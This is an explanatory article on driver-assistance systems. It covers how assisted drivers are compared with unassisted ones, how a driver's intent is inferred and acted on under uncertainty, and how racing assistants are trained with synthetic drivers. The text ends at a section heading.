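# Intent inference in driver assistance, and how assisted drivers compare with unassisted ones

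## What driver assistance does, and what it is compared with

Driver assistance is any system that warns a driver, or changes the steering, throttle or brakes, while a human is still driving. Cameras and radar track the road ahead, and if software estimates that the car is about to hit something or leave its lane, the car beeps, steers a little or brakes. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 39,254 deaths in motor vehicle crashes in 2024 and links many of the crashes to human error, which is the usual argument for fitting such systems.

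Researchers also build assistants for racing, where a driver works close to the limits of the car and small mistakes show immediately. Toyota Research Institute, which runs some of this work, says it aims to improve driving performance while preserving the driver's original intent as far as possible. These aims can conflict, because a system may make a drive safer by preventing what the driver was trying to do. Whether the system improved the drive also depends on how the driver would have done without it.

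### Warning, nudging and overriding

A warning system alerts the driver but does not operate the controls. Forward collision warning, for example, sounds a tone or flashes a light when the car is closing too fast on a slower vehicle. The driver may then brake, steer around the vehicle or do nothing.

A nudge is a small change to the driver's input that leaves the driver's action mostly in place. Lane keeping assistance is a common example. When the car nears a lane marking, the system turns the wheel slightly back, but a driver who means to cross can still steer across.

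An override replaces the driver's input with the system's. For example, automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a frontal collision is imminent and the driver has not braked.

The line between nudging and overriding the driver is not sharp. NHTSA also describes a form of AEB that adds brake pressure when the driver brakes too gently, which falls somewhere between the two. A product's name doesn't settle how it behaves either. Deylen, Terrell and colleagues, in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles after drivers complained to ANCAP, the Australasian car safety rating body, that lane systems "wrenched" the wheel from their hands. These systems nominally only nudge, but in some cars the driver needed more than 3.5 newton metres of steering torque to hold the intended line, which is over ANCAP's limit.

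SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind Levels 0 to 5, distinguishes driving automation from momentary assistance by duration. Driving automation performs part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis, whereas automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assistance intervene briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car ahead for as long as it is on, is Level 1. A car that also steers continuously along the middle of the lane is at Level 2. It handles speed and steering while the human watches and stays ready to step in.

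The term "driver assistance" is used inconsistently. SAE uses it more narrowly than most people do, as the name for Level 1, and NHTSA lists lane keeping assistance as an example of that level although SAE excludes it from its scale. The human's job matters more than the label when judging a system, because a supervisor who does badly may have stopped watching, whereas a driver who gets lane nudges is steering the whole time. A racing assistant that adjusts the controls for an entire lap therefore still counts as assistance, provided the driver keeps steering and working the pedals.

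### Why the driver's intent matters

Suppose a car on a two-lane road drifts towards the centre line. The driver may be reading a message, or she may have seen a cyclist ahead and be moving out to leave room. For the first second or so, the car's path and the camera's view of the lane marking are the same in both cases, but the assistance system should steer the car back into the lane only in the first case. The cases differ in the driver's intent, which is what she is trying to do over the next few seconds.

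In BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?*, a motoring journalist describes a test car that steered back towards a cyclist in the middle of an overtake, forcing the journalist to countersteer. Deylen and colleagues list cyclists, potholes and parked vehicles as things a driver may be avoiding when a lane system steers the other way, and they report that many annoyed drivers switch the system off. But making every system intervene less would also carry a risk. The same paper cites an estimate that unintended lane departures account for 55% of road deaths in Australia.

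The indicator is the obvious clue that a driver means to leave the lane, and using it cancels the steering correction. But drivers often don't signal, so a missing signal is weak evidence that the driver has drifted by accident. A former police driving instructor told BikeRadar that he rarely signals to pass a cyclist, since there is often nobody to benefit from the signal.

The driver's gaze is a better clue, and car safety ratings now take it into account. Under the *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car rating body, a car can earn three points for weakening or suppressing its steering correction when an unimpaired driver has their eyes on the road and makes inputs that suggest a deliberate crossing. Full-strength help must return within a second if the car can no longer determine the driver's state, and soon enough to prevent a lane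 departure during any glance away from the road of up to four seconds.

Euro NCAP does not allow such relaxation at the edge of the road, or when another vehicle is oncoming or overtaking. An attentive driver may well have a reason for crossing in these situations too, but a wrong inference would do far more harm.

Volvo has tried detecting the cyclist instead. Its system nudges the car away from a rider if the gap looks too small, then nudges it again if the car is about to cross the lane marking. The system needs to infer less about the driver because it can detect the reason for the manoeuvre, but it helps only with things its sensors can recognise.

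Intent matters more for some kinds of assistance than for others. Emergency braking can do a great deal without any model of the driver's aims, because hardly anyone means to hit the car in front. Assistance is harder when a competent driver could reasonably want either of two incompatible things. DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) built the racing assistant in *Dreaming to Assist* around such pairs of preferences: overtaking or staying behind, and being to the left or the right of an opponent.

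### Finding the unassisted driver

The baseline is the unassisted driver, meaning the same or a comparable driver doing the same task with the system absent or off. Nobody can observe the same drive both with and without assistance, so every study needs a substitute for the drive that did not happen.

The most direct comparison is with the same driver on an unassisted run. This removes differences between people, but drivers improve with practice, so if the assisted run comes last, that improvement is attributed to the system. Researchers can balance the order by having half the drivers start with assistance and half without. The comparison can still be skewed if something drivers learn during the assisted run carries over into the unassisted one.

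Tests that use machines in place of human drivers avoid the practice effect. To find the point at which a lane system intervenes, a Euro NCAP laboratory can send the car along the same path once with the system off and once with it on, then compare steering torque, speed or rate of turn. DeCastro and colleagues do something similar with synthetic drivers, which are programs trained to stand in for humans in simulation. They freeze each program so that it stops learning, then report how much its results change when the assistant is added. Freezing keeps practice from affecting the comparison, but it also prevents the program from learning to rely on the assistant or resist it, as a person might.

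Another approach is to assign different people at random to drive with or without the system. Practice then affects both groups alike, and differences in skill, nerves and eyesight tend to even out, though with only a few dozen people they may not. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 83 people in a racing simulator. The researchers asked participants to rate their driving experience on a five-point scale and formed groups with similar averages. Two groups of 29 each received a different kind of assistance and averaged 2.17 and 2.21, while the 25 people with no assistance averaged 2.28. A score of 2 covers anyone who has driven but never raced, so the scale is coarse where most participants seem to fall.

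The study's design provides a better check, because everyone drove without help for five minutes before and after a ten-minute session under their group's condition. Oh and colleagues also told all participants, including those who would get no help, that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, because believing they had help could change how people drove.

The unassisted group shows how much drivers improve through practice alone. Suppose the assisted drivers leave the track six times an hour in their first session and twice an hour in their second. Without an unassisted group, the whole reduction of four would seem to come from the system. If the unassisted drivers go from six to four over the same sessions, practice accounts for two of those four and the system for the other two.

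Real crashes are too rare to wait for in a simulator or on a test track, so researchers use crash and insurance records to compare similar cars with and without the equipment. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, draws on many comparisons within the same car models, some of which find far fewer rear-end crashes with AEB. These records cover real drivers and real crashes, but researchers did not assign the cars. People who pay extra for a safety option may be more careful than people who don't, drive more miles, or use different roads, and any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the equipment.

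Drivers also don't always use the equipment they have. Mueller cites observations of more than 2,000 vehicles brought to dealerships in 2023. AEB was on in 93% of them, but among cars with lane departure warning and no steering correction, only 57% had the warning on. A comparison of cars with and without that warning therefore measures the effect of owning it, which is probably smaller than the effect of driving with it on. Cars without AEB will also increasingly be old ones, because 20 manufacturers with 99% of US light-vehicle sales now fit it to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles.

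Some studies include no unassisted drivers. When researchers compare Level 2 cars with cars that have only crash avoidance features, both groups of drivers have help. Likewise, an assistant that outperforms another may still be worse than no assistant. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) address this by comparing their lane-change assistant in simulation with both a human alone and automation alone.

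### Scoring a drive

Several of the measures used to compare assisted and unassisted drivers come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it act, scoring what happens and adjusting the program to score higher.

The program's *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "If the car ahead is close and the left side is clear, steer left" could be a fragment of one, although a trained policy is usually a neural network with no readable lines. The *reward* is the number that the program receives after each action. DeCastro and colleagues give a negative reward for a collision, another for straying too far off the track and a positive one for reaching the finish, and they add rewards for the particular objective, such as overtaking. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trial:

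$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. *Value* looks forward: it is the return that the program can expect from the present situation onwards if it keeps to its policy. A car that arrives much too fast at a hairpin bend may have lost no points so far, yet the value of its situation is low, because it is about to leave the track.

Return depends on whose objective defines the rewards. A drive that finishes ahead of the opponent scores well if the driver wanted to overtake and badly if the driver wanted to stay behind. *Progress*, the distance covered along the track or route in a trial, is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself measure whether the assistant helped the driver do what they wanted.

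A collision count needs a denominator. Oh and colleagues divide collisions by the minutes spent within three metres of an opponent, since a driver can only hit an opponent who is nearby. They divide excursions off the track by the length of the whole session, since those can happen anywhere.

*Intervention size* is the distance between what the driver commanded and what the vehicle received:

$$\lVert u_{\text{driver}} - u_{\text{vehicle}} \rVert_2$$

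Steering can be scaled from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the pedals from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the driver commands 0.2 steering and 0.8 throttle and the vehicle receives 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the intervention size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Frequent small corrections and rare large ones can give the same average over a drive, so it helps to look at the distribution of sizes as well.

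DeCastro and colleagues use a similar measure in training. They penalise the size of the assistant's own command, which the simulator adds to the driver's before limiting the sum to between −1 and 1. If the driver is already at full throttle and the assistant adds 0.5, the assistant is given a penalty of 0.5 even though the car still receives the driver's command unchanged.

Any single measure can be misleading on its own. The table below uses invented data for a driver who wants to overtake and does ten trials in each condition. The reward is 1 point per 100 metres of progress, 5 points for a completed overtake and minus 10 points for a collision.

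| | Mean progress | Overtakes in 10 trials | Collisions in 10 trials | Mean return | Mean intervention size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 800 m | 5 | 2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| With a useful assistant | 900 m | 8 | 1 | 12.0 | 0.2 |
| With an assistant that stops the car | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

The assistant in the last row holds the brakes on at the start line while the driver presses the throttle. It has no collisions and the worst figure in every other column. Dividing collisions by time would not reveal the problem, because the rate would also be zero. DeCastro and colleagues observed a similar failure in one of the assistants they used for comparison, which got stuck between helping drivers go left and helping them go right, and stopped moving.

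Comparing returns reveals the problem here only because the rewards are in reasonable proportion. With a collision penalty of 200 points instead of 10, the driver alone averages −29.5 and the useful assistant −7, so the stopped car, which still scores zero, has the highest return.

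## Inferring what the driver intends, and acting on an uncertain guess

Scoring a drive by its return requires knowing what the driver wanted. In an experiment, researchers can tell the driver to overtake, but on the road the system has to infer the driver's aim from their behaviour, early enough for help to be useful. At best, it can infer a probability. It then needs a rule for acting on that probability, because the manoeuvre is usually over before the system can be certain.

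### The cues

When the driver hasn't signalled, steering and pedal movements are the most direct evidence of intent, but many of them are consistent with more than one intention. A driver who presses the throttle behind a slower car may be starting to overtake, or may be closing a gap that had grown too long. The surrounding traffic helps to distinguish the two. For example, a driver who is catching up with a lorry while the next lane is empty has a reason to pull out and room to do it.

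*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) compared such cues for predicting lane changes on motorways. The data came from drone recordings of about 45,000 km of driving, all in sunny daytime weather. They included each vehicle's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, plus the gap and relative speed to up to eight neighbouring vehicles. The vehicle's own motion mattered most. Adding the neighbours helped the better model mainly when it had to predict several seconds ahead, probably because the traffic that gives a driver a reason to change lane is there before the car starts moving sideways.

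Drone footage doesn't show where drivers are looking. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) tests whether gaze helps predict what the driver of the camera-equipped car will do next. Accuracy was 68.1% without gaze, 71.6% with the gaze marked on the image of the road, and up to 74.6% when the model received a crop of the image around the point of gaze. With the smallest crop, accuracy was 67.9%, slightly worse than without gaze.

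Measurement error may be part of the reason. One camera films the driver's face and another films the road. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) warns that errors in gaze estimation or calibration can shift the gaze point mapped onto the road image away from what the driver is looking at. A small crop around that point might then show a hedge instead of the cyclist the driver is watching.

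### Bayesian inference over a list of goals

One way to combine cues starts from a list of goals that the driver might have, such as overtaking and staying behind. Each goal $g$ has a *prior*, which is its probability before the latest cue. It also has a *likelihood*, which is the probability that a driver with that goal would take the observed action $a$. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

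The likelihood requires a model of how people act. In the *noisily rational* model, people usually choose actions that serve their goal well and sometimes choose worse ones:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(a')}}$$

Here $C_g(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ to someone pursuing goal $g$, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose low-cost actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and at a very high $\beta$ people almost always choose the action with the lowest cost. Suppose an overtaking driver's costs are 0 for pressing the throttle, 0.7 for holding it steady and 1.8 for braking. The probabilities of these actions are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$, and about 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02 with $\beta = 2$.

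Now suppose that overtaking and staying behind start at 0.5 each, and that a throttle input has probability 0.6 under overtaking and 0.2 under staying behind. The driver presses the throttle:

$$P(\text{overtake}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

A second such throttle input raises the probability of overtaking from 0.75 to 0.9. Each input triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 9:1.

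The estimate depends a good deal on how often the driver usually overtakes. If this driver overtakes on only one in ten such occasions, two throttle inputs raise the probability to only 0.5, and it takes four to reach 0.9.

The calculation also treats every input as new evidence. A driver who presses the pedal once and holds it for a fifth of a second produces five readings at 25 frames per second. Tripling the odds for each reading would give 243:1, although the driver made only one movement. Kılınç and colleagues similarly assume that each observation depends only on the current intention, and they accept that this holds only approximately. A designer can reduce the overcounting by treating a sustained press as one cue.

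### Learning from recorded manoeuvres

Researchers can also train a classifier, instead of writing down costs, using recordings in which each moment is labelled with what happened next. In Kılınç and colleagues' data, the label is "left" if the vehicle changes to the left lane within a set number of seconds, "right" if it changes to the right, and "keep" otherwise. This is convenient, but it equates the driver's intention with the outcome. A driver who wanted to change lanes but gave up because the gap closed is labelled "keep", though this is the kind of driver who might have wanted help.

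Their more accurate classifier is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On its own it judges each frame separately, so its answer can flicker. The researchers therefore place it inside a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the intention as an unobserved state that tends to persist from one frame to the next:

$$P(I_t \mid O_{1:t}) \propto P(O_t \mid I_t) \sum_{I_{t-1}} P(I_t \mid I_{t-1})\, P(I_{t-1} \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

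$I_t$ is the intention at frame $t$ and $O_t$ is the measurement. The sum carries the previous estimate forward, allowing for the chance that the driver has changed plans, and the factor in front of it updates the result with the new measurement. The filter's output changed about a third less often than that of a classifier given the same recent frames in a stack, at similar accuracy.

Memory also helps when sensors drop out. One test removed even the data on the vehicle's own motion for stretches of time. In that test, a version of the filter using a different statistical model was right about 65% of the time from single frames and about 85% of the time with a memory of 3.2 seconds or more.

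A hidden state can be something other than a manoeuvre, such as whether the driver currently finds the task easy or difficult, which Wu and colleagues' lane-change assistant estimates. The estimate is imperfect, so the researchers designed the controller to keep traffic stable even when the estimate is wrong. *Driver-WM* (2026) learns a *world model* of the driver, which predicts posture, hand movements and attention from the traffic outside. DeCastro and colleagues' racing assistant also has a learned predictor of intent. Learned states can capture habits that nobody thought to list, but if a state has no clear meaning, it is hard to say how much harm a wrong guess about it would do.

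*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives three frames from the front camera and a description of the driver's steering, pedals and attention. In one case, the driver brakes hard and glances left while a fire engine approaches, and the model infers that the driver is probably yielding. It then selects the driver's plan, the automated system's plan or a mixture of the two.

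The researchers tested this on 40 scenarios with a simulated human. When the human's plan was right only a quarter of the time, the system accepted every correct plan, but one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong. Survey respondents agreed with its choices in 92% of cases. Both tests measured whether the chosen plan was sensible, not whether the inferred intent matched what a real driver was trying to do.

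### How early and how accurately

The table gives the accuracy that Kılınç and colleagues report for their boosted-tree filter, next to published results for a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs different moments in a sequence against each other. The two models were probably tested on different samples, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Prediction horizon | Boosted-tree filter | Transformer |
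|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99.5% | not reported |
| 2 s | 99.2% | not reported |
| 3 s | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 89.2% | 83.9% |

With a six-second horizon, the model predicts whether a lane change will occur at some point in the next six seconds, so a correct prediction may come only one second before the change. Kılınç and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model predicted the correct side a given time before the crossing and did not change that prediction afterwards. On this stricter test, the filter did better than the unfiltered classifiers for lead times of up to about three seconds.

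Even then, lead time is measured up to the moment the vehicle crosses the lane marking, by which time the driver has already been steering towards it. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) instead measures from the start of the manoeuvre, testing predictions 3, 2, 1 and 0 seconds before it. Every method it compares improves as the start approaches. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which predicting further ahead gives earlier warning but relies on fainter cues. Longer horizons can also produce false alarms, so *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) suggests shorter horizons where needless evasive manoeuvres would be harmful.

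Even a couple of seconds' warning can prevent a crash. In a scenario from *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), another vehicle merges in front of an automated car. Without prediction, the car starts braking 0.97 seconds before the collision. With a model that predicts the lane change about 2.5 seconds before the other vehicle crosses the lane marking, the car responds about 3.5 seconds ahead and avoids the crash.

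Most of these figures are for predicting other people's vehicles from outside. An assistant can also measure its own driver's pedal and steering movements, so it may predict better. The 74.6% figure for predicting a car's own driver doesn't show whether it does, because that test includes manoeuvres such as slowing down and so can't be compared with the lane-change figures.

A bigger problem is that the test sets contain far more lane changes than ordinary driving does. At a four-second horizon, the boosted-tree filter caught about 93% of lane changes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of lane-keeping samples. Suppose that on a real motorway one moment in 50 comes shortly before a lane change. Out of 1,000 moments, the filter would flag 18 or 19 of the 20 that come before a lane change and about 17 of the other 980, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

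If a system acts on a probability, that probability has to be accurate. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, lane changes follow about 80% of the moments when it gives them a probability of 0.8. For the boosted-tree filter, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 5.6 percentage points. Isotonic regression, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies while keeping their order, reduced the gap to 2.2 points. Before this correction, lane changes were much more common than predicted when the filter gave probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4. The average error can be small even if the error is large near the probability at which a system starts to act.

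### When to help and when to wait

Return to the driver who has pressed the throttle once, so that the probability of overtaking is 0.75. Suppose that helping with an overtake is worth 10 if the driver wants to overtake and costs 40 if the driver wants to stay behind, while doing nothing is worth 0. With $p$ as the probability of overtaking, helping pays when

$$10p - 40(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{40}{40+10} = 0.8$$

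At a probability of 0.75, the expected value of helping is −2.5, so the system should wait. A second throttle input raises the probability to 0.9 and the expected value to 5, so the system should then help.

Waiting has value because the next input may make the driver's intention clearer. When the probability of overtaking is 0.75, there is an even chance that the next input is another press of the throttle, after which helping is worth 5. Any other input lowers the probability to 0.6, and the system does not help, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 on average.

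That calculation assumes help is worth as much later as it is now. Suppose instead that by the second cue the overtake is half over and correct help is worth only 4. The threshold rises to 40/44, or about 0.91, so a probability of 0.9 is no longer enough. The system has identified the right goal but never had a good moment to help, because its evidence was too weak at first and by the second cue help was worth too little to justify the risk. Better cues would solve this, as would help that does less harm when the guess is wrong.

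The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If correct help brought 40 units of benefit and wrong help did 10 units of harm, the system should act whenever its guess is more than 20% likely to be right. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to judge whether a predictor is good enough. The same predictor might be fine for deciding when to lighten a steering correction on an empty road and unacceptable for deciding when to pull out into oncoming traffic.

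### Scaling the help with confidence

The choice need not be all or nothing. *Policy blending* mixes the driver's command with the one the system would give for the likeliest goal:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{driver}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{system}}$$

The system's share of control, $\alpha$, runs from 0 to 1. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, a paper on remotely operated robots, proposes that this share depend on confidence in the prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa then ran a user study in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) and concluded that the best share varies with the context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

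With two goals, a simple rule sets the system's share of control to $\alpha = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely goal. The system contributes nothing when the goals are equally likely and has full control when one is certain. In the running example, it would have half the control after one throttle input and 80% after two.

Whether this beats waiting depends on how harm grows with the size of the help. If half the help brings half the benefit and half the harm, then at 0.75 it has an expected value of −1.25, and the system has simply made a smaller bad bet. But a driver can easily correct a slight push in the wrong direction and may not be able to correct a strong one. Suppose that the benefit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the harm grows with its square:

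$$10p\,\alpha - 40(1-p)\,\alpha^2$$

At $p = 0.75$ the best share is now 0.375, with an expected value of about 1.4. At $p = 0.9$ full help is best. So scaling suits help that the driver can overrule while it is still small. It is much less suited to a manoeuvre such as pulling out, because half a lane change leaves the car straddling two lanes.

Blending can also fail when either the driver or the machine has two reasonable options. If there is an obstacle ahead, steering left or right is safe, but the average of the two goes straight into the obstacle. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that a weighted average follows from its more general model only if the models of the operator and the machine each have a single peak, meaning that one action is most likely and the alternatives become less likely on either side of it. It also proves that such blending is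 in general suboptimal when safety, efficiency and agreement between operator and machine are judged together.

### Choosing an action that suits every likely goal

Blending as described above commits to the likeliest goal and ignores the rest. Another approach compares actions by their average cost over all the goals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(a)$$

$Q_g(a)$ is the total cost of taking action $a$ now and then pursuing goal $g$ as well as possible. With invented costs, the calculation for a driver coming up behind a slower car might look like this:

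| Action by the system | Cost if overtaking | Cost if staying behind | Average at p = 0.5 | Average at p = 0.75 | Average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate and start to pull out | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Brake and settle in behind | 30 | 0 | 15 | 22.5 | 27 |
| Hold speed and keep a usable gap | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 7.7 |

Holding speed is the best action when the probability that the driver wants to overtake is 0.5 or 0.75, even though it is never best when the driver's goal is known. The system can therefore do something useful before it knows what the driver wants. At 0.9, it switches to helping with the overtake.

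*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) developed this approach for robots. An exact solution would have to consider everything the robot might later learn about the user's goal, which is intractable. *Hindsight optimisation* avoids this by scoring each action as if the goal will become known immediately afterwards. It therefore ignores the value of any information an action would bring, so a driver-assistance system using it would never ease off briefly just to see what the driver does alone.

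In their user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with a system that predicted one goal and then blended its commands with the user's. Ratings were mixed despite the better performance, because some users minded giving up control.

### When the right goal is missing

All of this assumes that the driver's goal is among those the system considers. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier work assumed the possible goals, the user's behavior under each goal, and the environment's response were known. Classifiers have a similar problem. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that methods trained on data often struggle with intents outside their training examples.

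Bayes' rule can't show that the driver's true goal is missing from the list, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. Suppose that a driver brakes early to turn into a driveway, and that the list contains only overtaking and staying behind. Such braking might have a probability of 0.01 if the driver meant to stay behind and 0.0001 if the driver meant to overtake. With equal priors, the probability of staying behind is then 0.99. A system that sets its share of control by this probability would take almost full control, even though neither goal explains the braking well.

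Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, deal with this by estimating $\beta$ separately for each goal. Instead of assuming that the user is fairly rational, they calculate how rational the user would have to be if a given goal were the true one:

$$\hat{\beta}_g = \frac{tk}{2D_g}$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far and $k$ is the number of control dimensions. The excess cost $D_g$ is the user's cost so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from here, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start. A user heading straight for the goal has a small excess cost and a high $\hat{\beta}_g$. If $\hat{\beta}_g$ is low for every goal, the list of goals is probably incomplete.

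The user's share of control is 1 or $1/\hat{\beta}_g$, whichever is smaller, using the likeliest goal. With ten time steps and two controls, an excess cost of 2 gives a $\hat{\beta}_g$ of 5 and leaves the user 20% of the control. An excess cost of 20 gives 0.5, so the user keeps all of it. (The researchers also add a small constant to the excess cost, which prevents a division by zero when someone moves perfectly.)

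In tests of the method, people steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard. In one demonstration, the user's goal was not on the system's list. The ordinary probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, which would have left the user with no control, but the estimates of $\hat{\beta}_g$ stayed low enough for the user to keep full control.

Eleven people then used the arm with the new method, with standard blending and without help. When their goal was on the list, the new method did about as well as standard blending and better than no help. When the goal was missing, standard blending led to more errors and more key presses than the new method. The new method then did about as well as no help, which is as much as one can expect from a system that doesn't recognise the task. After five demonstrations of each new task, the system learned the missing goal and could assist with it.

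Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may misclassify an extremely erratic user pursuing a listed goal as someone doing something new. This error matters more in a car than on a simulated arm, because a panicking driver would get less help when help might be most useful. Protection would then have to come from a system that does not need to know the driver's aim.

A system can also build the list from the scene. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera on a robot arm to find objects that the gripper could grasp, then updates the probability that each is the intended one as the operator moves the arm. In recordings of 20 manipulation steps, the objects it identified always included the one the operator intended. A car could similarly list the gaps, side roads and cyclists that it detects.

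The system would have to be much faster to work in a car, though. It needed 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction, and each round of visual processing took over four seconds. This was acceptable with almost 50 seconds left before the first grasp. The list also stays fixed once each round of inference begins, so it would not include a cyclist who came into view afterwards.

### Changes of mind, and the system's own influence

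A driver may start to overtake and then decide against it. The simple Bayesian calculation handles this badly because it treats the goal as constant and never discounts old evidence. In the running example, any input other than a press of the throttle has probability 0.4 under overtaking and 0.8 under staying behind, so it halves the odds of overtaking. After ten throttle inputs, those odds are 59,049:1. The driver would then have to give 14 contrary inputs in a row to bring the probability of overtaking below 0.8, and the system would be pushing the wrong way for most of that time.

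A hidden Markov model recovers much faster because it allows for the driver changing goals. If the driver has a 5% chance of changing goals between inputs, ten throttle presses raise the probability of overtaking to about 0.97, and two contrary inputs are then enough to lower it below 0.8. But the system can never become as certain, and a single stray input has more effect. The right switching rate has to be estimated from data, and recordings that label abandoned overtakes as lane keeping are a poor source for that estimate.

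The hardest failure to detect occurs when the system counts its own influence as evidence of the driver's intent. Suppose that after the first throttle input, the assistant takes half of the control and adds some throttle. The car speeds up and closes on the vehicle ahead. If the predictor uses the car's motion as a cue, it treats this as another sign of overtaking. The probability rises to 0.9 and the assistant adds more throttle, even though the driver has done nothing new.

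Inferring intent from the driver's pedal input instead of the car's motion removes the most obvious part of the loop, but the driver also reacts to the assistance. Someone who wants to overtake may ease off the throttle because the car is already accelerating, which looks like a wish to stay behind. The likelihood therefore has to be the probability of the driver's action given both the goal and what the assistant was doing. The drone recordings cannot be used to estimate this probability, because that requires recordings of people driving with the assistant on.

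Dragan and Srinivasa had already named the loop between prediction and user behaviour as a challenge for shared control. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a related problem in cars that drive themselves but may ask the human to take over. If the car prompts the driver to look at some roadworks and the driver glances up, the glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the camera records the same gaze either way. *Driver-WM* is designed to predict such reactions, on the grounds that braking or changing lane affects how quickly and safely a driver re-engages.

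Feng recommends randomised comparisons in simulators to find out what a prompt or other intervention changes. Feng also recommends testing predictors on new drivers and on forms of interaction that were absent from the training data. For a driving assistant, the latter would mean training the predictor on drives with one pattern of help and testing it on drives with another.

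## Training an assistant to serve the driver's objective

A designer can set the penalties and thresholds that determine when an assistant acts on its guess about the driver, or the assistant can learn when to act by trial and error. Dream2Assist, a racing assistant that DeCastro and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute published in October 2024, learns in a simulator with synthetic drivers whose objectives the researchers chose. Training rewards the assistant for helping each driver pursue that driver's objective and penalizes it for every correction it makes.

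### Synthetic drivers with opposed objectives

To find out what people try to do in a race, DeCastro and colleagues had 48 people drive a simulator against recorded opponents and asked them after each trial whether they had tried to overtake. Drivers said they had tried in 89% of trials and succeeded in 70% of trials, and nearly half of all trials included a collision, so an assistant had plenty of room to help. Drivers overtook on the left about as often as on the right.

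The researchers then trained a separate assistant for each of two pairs of objectives: overtaking or staying behind, and keeping to the opponent's left or right. Most people have no lasting preference for left or right, since only 6 of the 48 drivers significantly favoured one side. But a driver still has to pick a side in each overtake, and an assistant that steers towards the other side could cause a crash.

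Each synthetic driver learns by reinforcement learning. It receives the task reward that all the drivers share, which covers collisions, leaving the track and finishing, plus a reward for its own objective:

$$r^{\text{overtake}}_t = 10\,(\Delta s_t - \Delta s_{t-1})$$

$$r^{\text{stay}}_t = (s_t - s_{t-1}) - 2\,(\Delta s_t - \Delta s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the car's distance along the track and $\Delta s_t$ is its lead over the opponent, which is negative when the car is behind. An overtaking driver earns 10 points for each metre it gains on the opponent. The stay-behind reward gives a point for each metre of progress and, within 50 metres of the opponent, deducts two for each metre gained on it. Just flipping the sign of the overtaking reward would let the driver score by reversing away from the opponent. With the stay-behind reward, the driver loses a point overall for each extra metre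 of progress within 50 metres of the opponent and gains one further back, so a well-trained driver should close to about 50 metres and hold the gap.

Drivers with a preferred side also earn a reward for gaining on the opponent, and a second reward that increases the further they are to that side of the opponent's car.

The researchers save copies of each driver during its training. The final copy is the expert for its objective, and the earlier copies are the imperfect drivers, which pursue the same objective less well. This method of training an agent with partners of varied skill, called *fictitious co-play*, is meant to stop the assistant from relying on any single partner's habits.

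A half-trained network is a questionable model of a human novice. The network makes mistakes because it has not learned what to do in some situations, whereas a person may know where to brake and still brake late because of nerves. DeCastro and colleagues note that their method would also work with synthetic drivers produced in other ways.

### A world model that includes the driver

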